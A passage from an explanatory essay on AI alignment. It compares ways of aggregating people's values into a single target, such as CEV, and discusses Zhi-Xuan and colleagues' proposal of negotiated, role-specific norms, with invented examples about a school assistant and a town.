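| Ku's "center of gravity" | Tries to produce them by extrapolation | Yes, for rankings of outcomes | Largely, since it uses whole rankings |
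| CEV's measure of coherence | Extrapolates people and discounts muddle | Not guaranteed without a further check | Not if it measures each wish separately |
| Coherent Aggregated Volition | Doesn't need them | Trades consistency against other criteria | Only as far as similarity captures them |

The rules that combine whole utility functions or rankings do best in this comparison, but they require the most information about each person and assume that a person's values fit into a single scale or ranking.

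### Agreed norms instead of one target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that assumption. They argue that some of a person's values may be incommensurable, so that the person neither prefers one option to another nor is indifferent between them. Rita, for example, may have no fixed rate at which she would trade rights against harm. They also argue that a rational agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility. If they are right, Harsanyi's axioms are too strong, both for people and for the target, and a builder who insists on a complete ranking from Rita will have to invent part of it.

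They also think that combining preferences loses the content of people's values. People construct their preferences from reasons and evaluative concepts, and a utility function doesn't record what those concepts mean. Developers also currently confuse judgments by a particular norm, such as whether a response is harmless, with judgments about what is best overall. The combined preferences may not track anyone's welfare or what is morally acceptable.

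Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore give up the single target. They want many AI systems, each of which follows standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as brief and meant to open up research.

Negotiation could better protect the links between a person's values than a vote on separate questions. Chen could refuse to accept local police unless the agreement also provided for an elected council. Using separate systems reduces the need for one coherent set of values. The assistant at Emil's school and the one that plans the town's bus routes could use different senses of "harm" as long as their decisions didn't affect each other.

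People rarely negotiate everything at once. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Each decision may have majority support when the party makes it, but together they can commit it to something that most members reject. An AI system whose norms accumulate over the years could end up in the same position, and someone would have to decide which norm gives way.

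People also have to put norms into words. If Hanna, Dev and Rita all agreed that an assistant must never help with anything wrong, they would be agreeing to three different rules. The phrase "a good assistant" is no clearer, since a pupil may think it means one that gives the answer and a teacher may think it means one that explains the method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, because they want AI systems to learn what people's evaluative concepts mean. Their proposal still needs a method for doing that and for handling differences between people's concepts.

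A narrower role makes this easier. The parents at Emil's school can go through the punishments that teachers use and say which ones the assistant may recommend, without settling what "cruel" means in war, farming or medicine. If they did this before agreeing to "Never be cruel to a child", they would find out that Emil doesn't count mockery as cruel, and could still write a separate rule about it.
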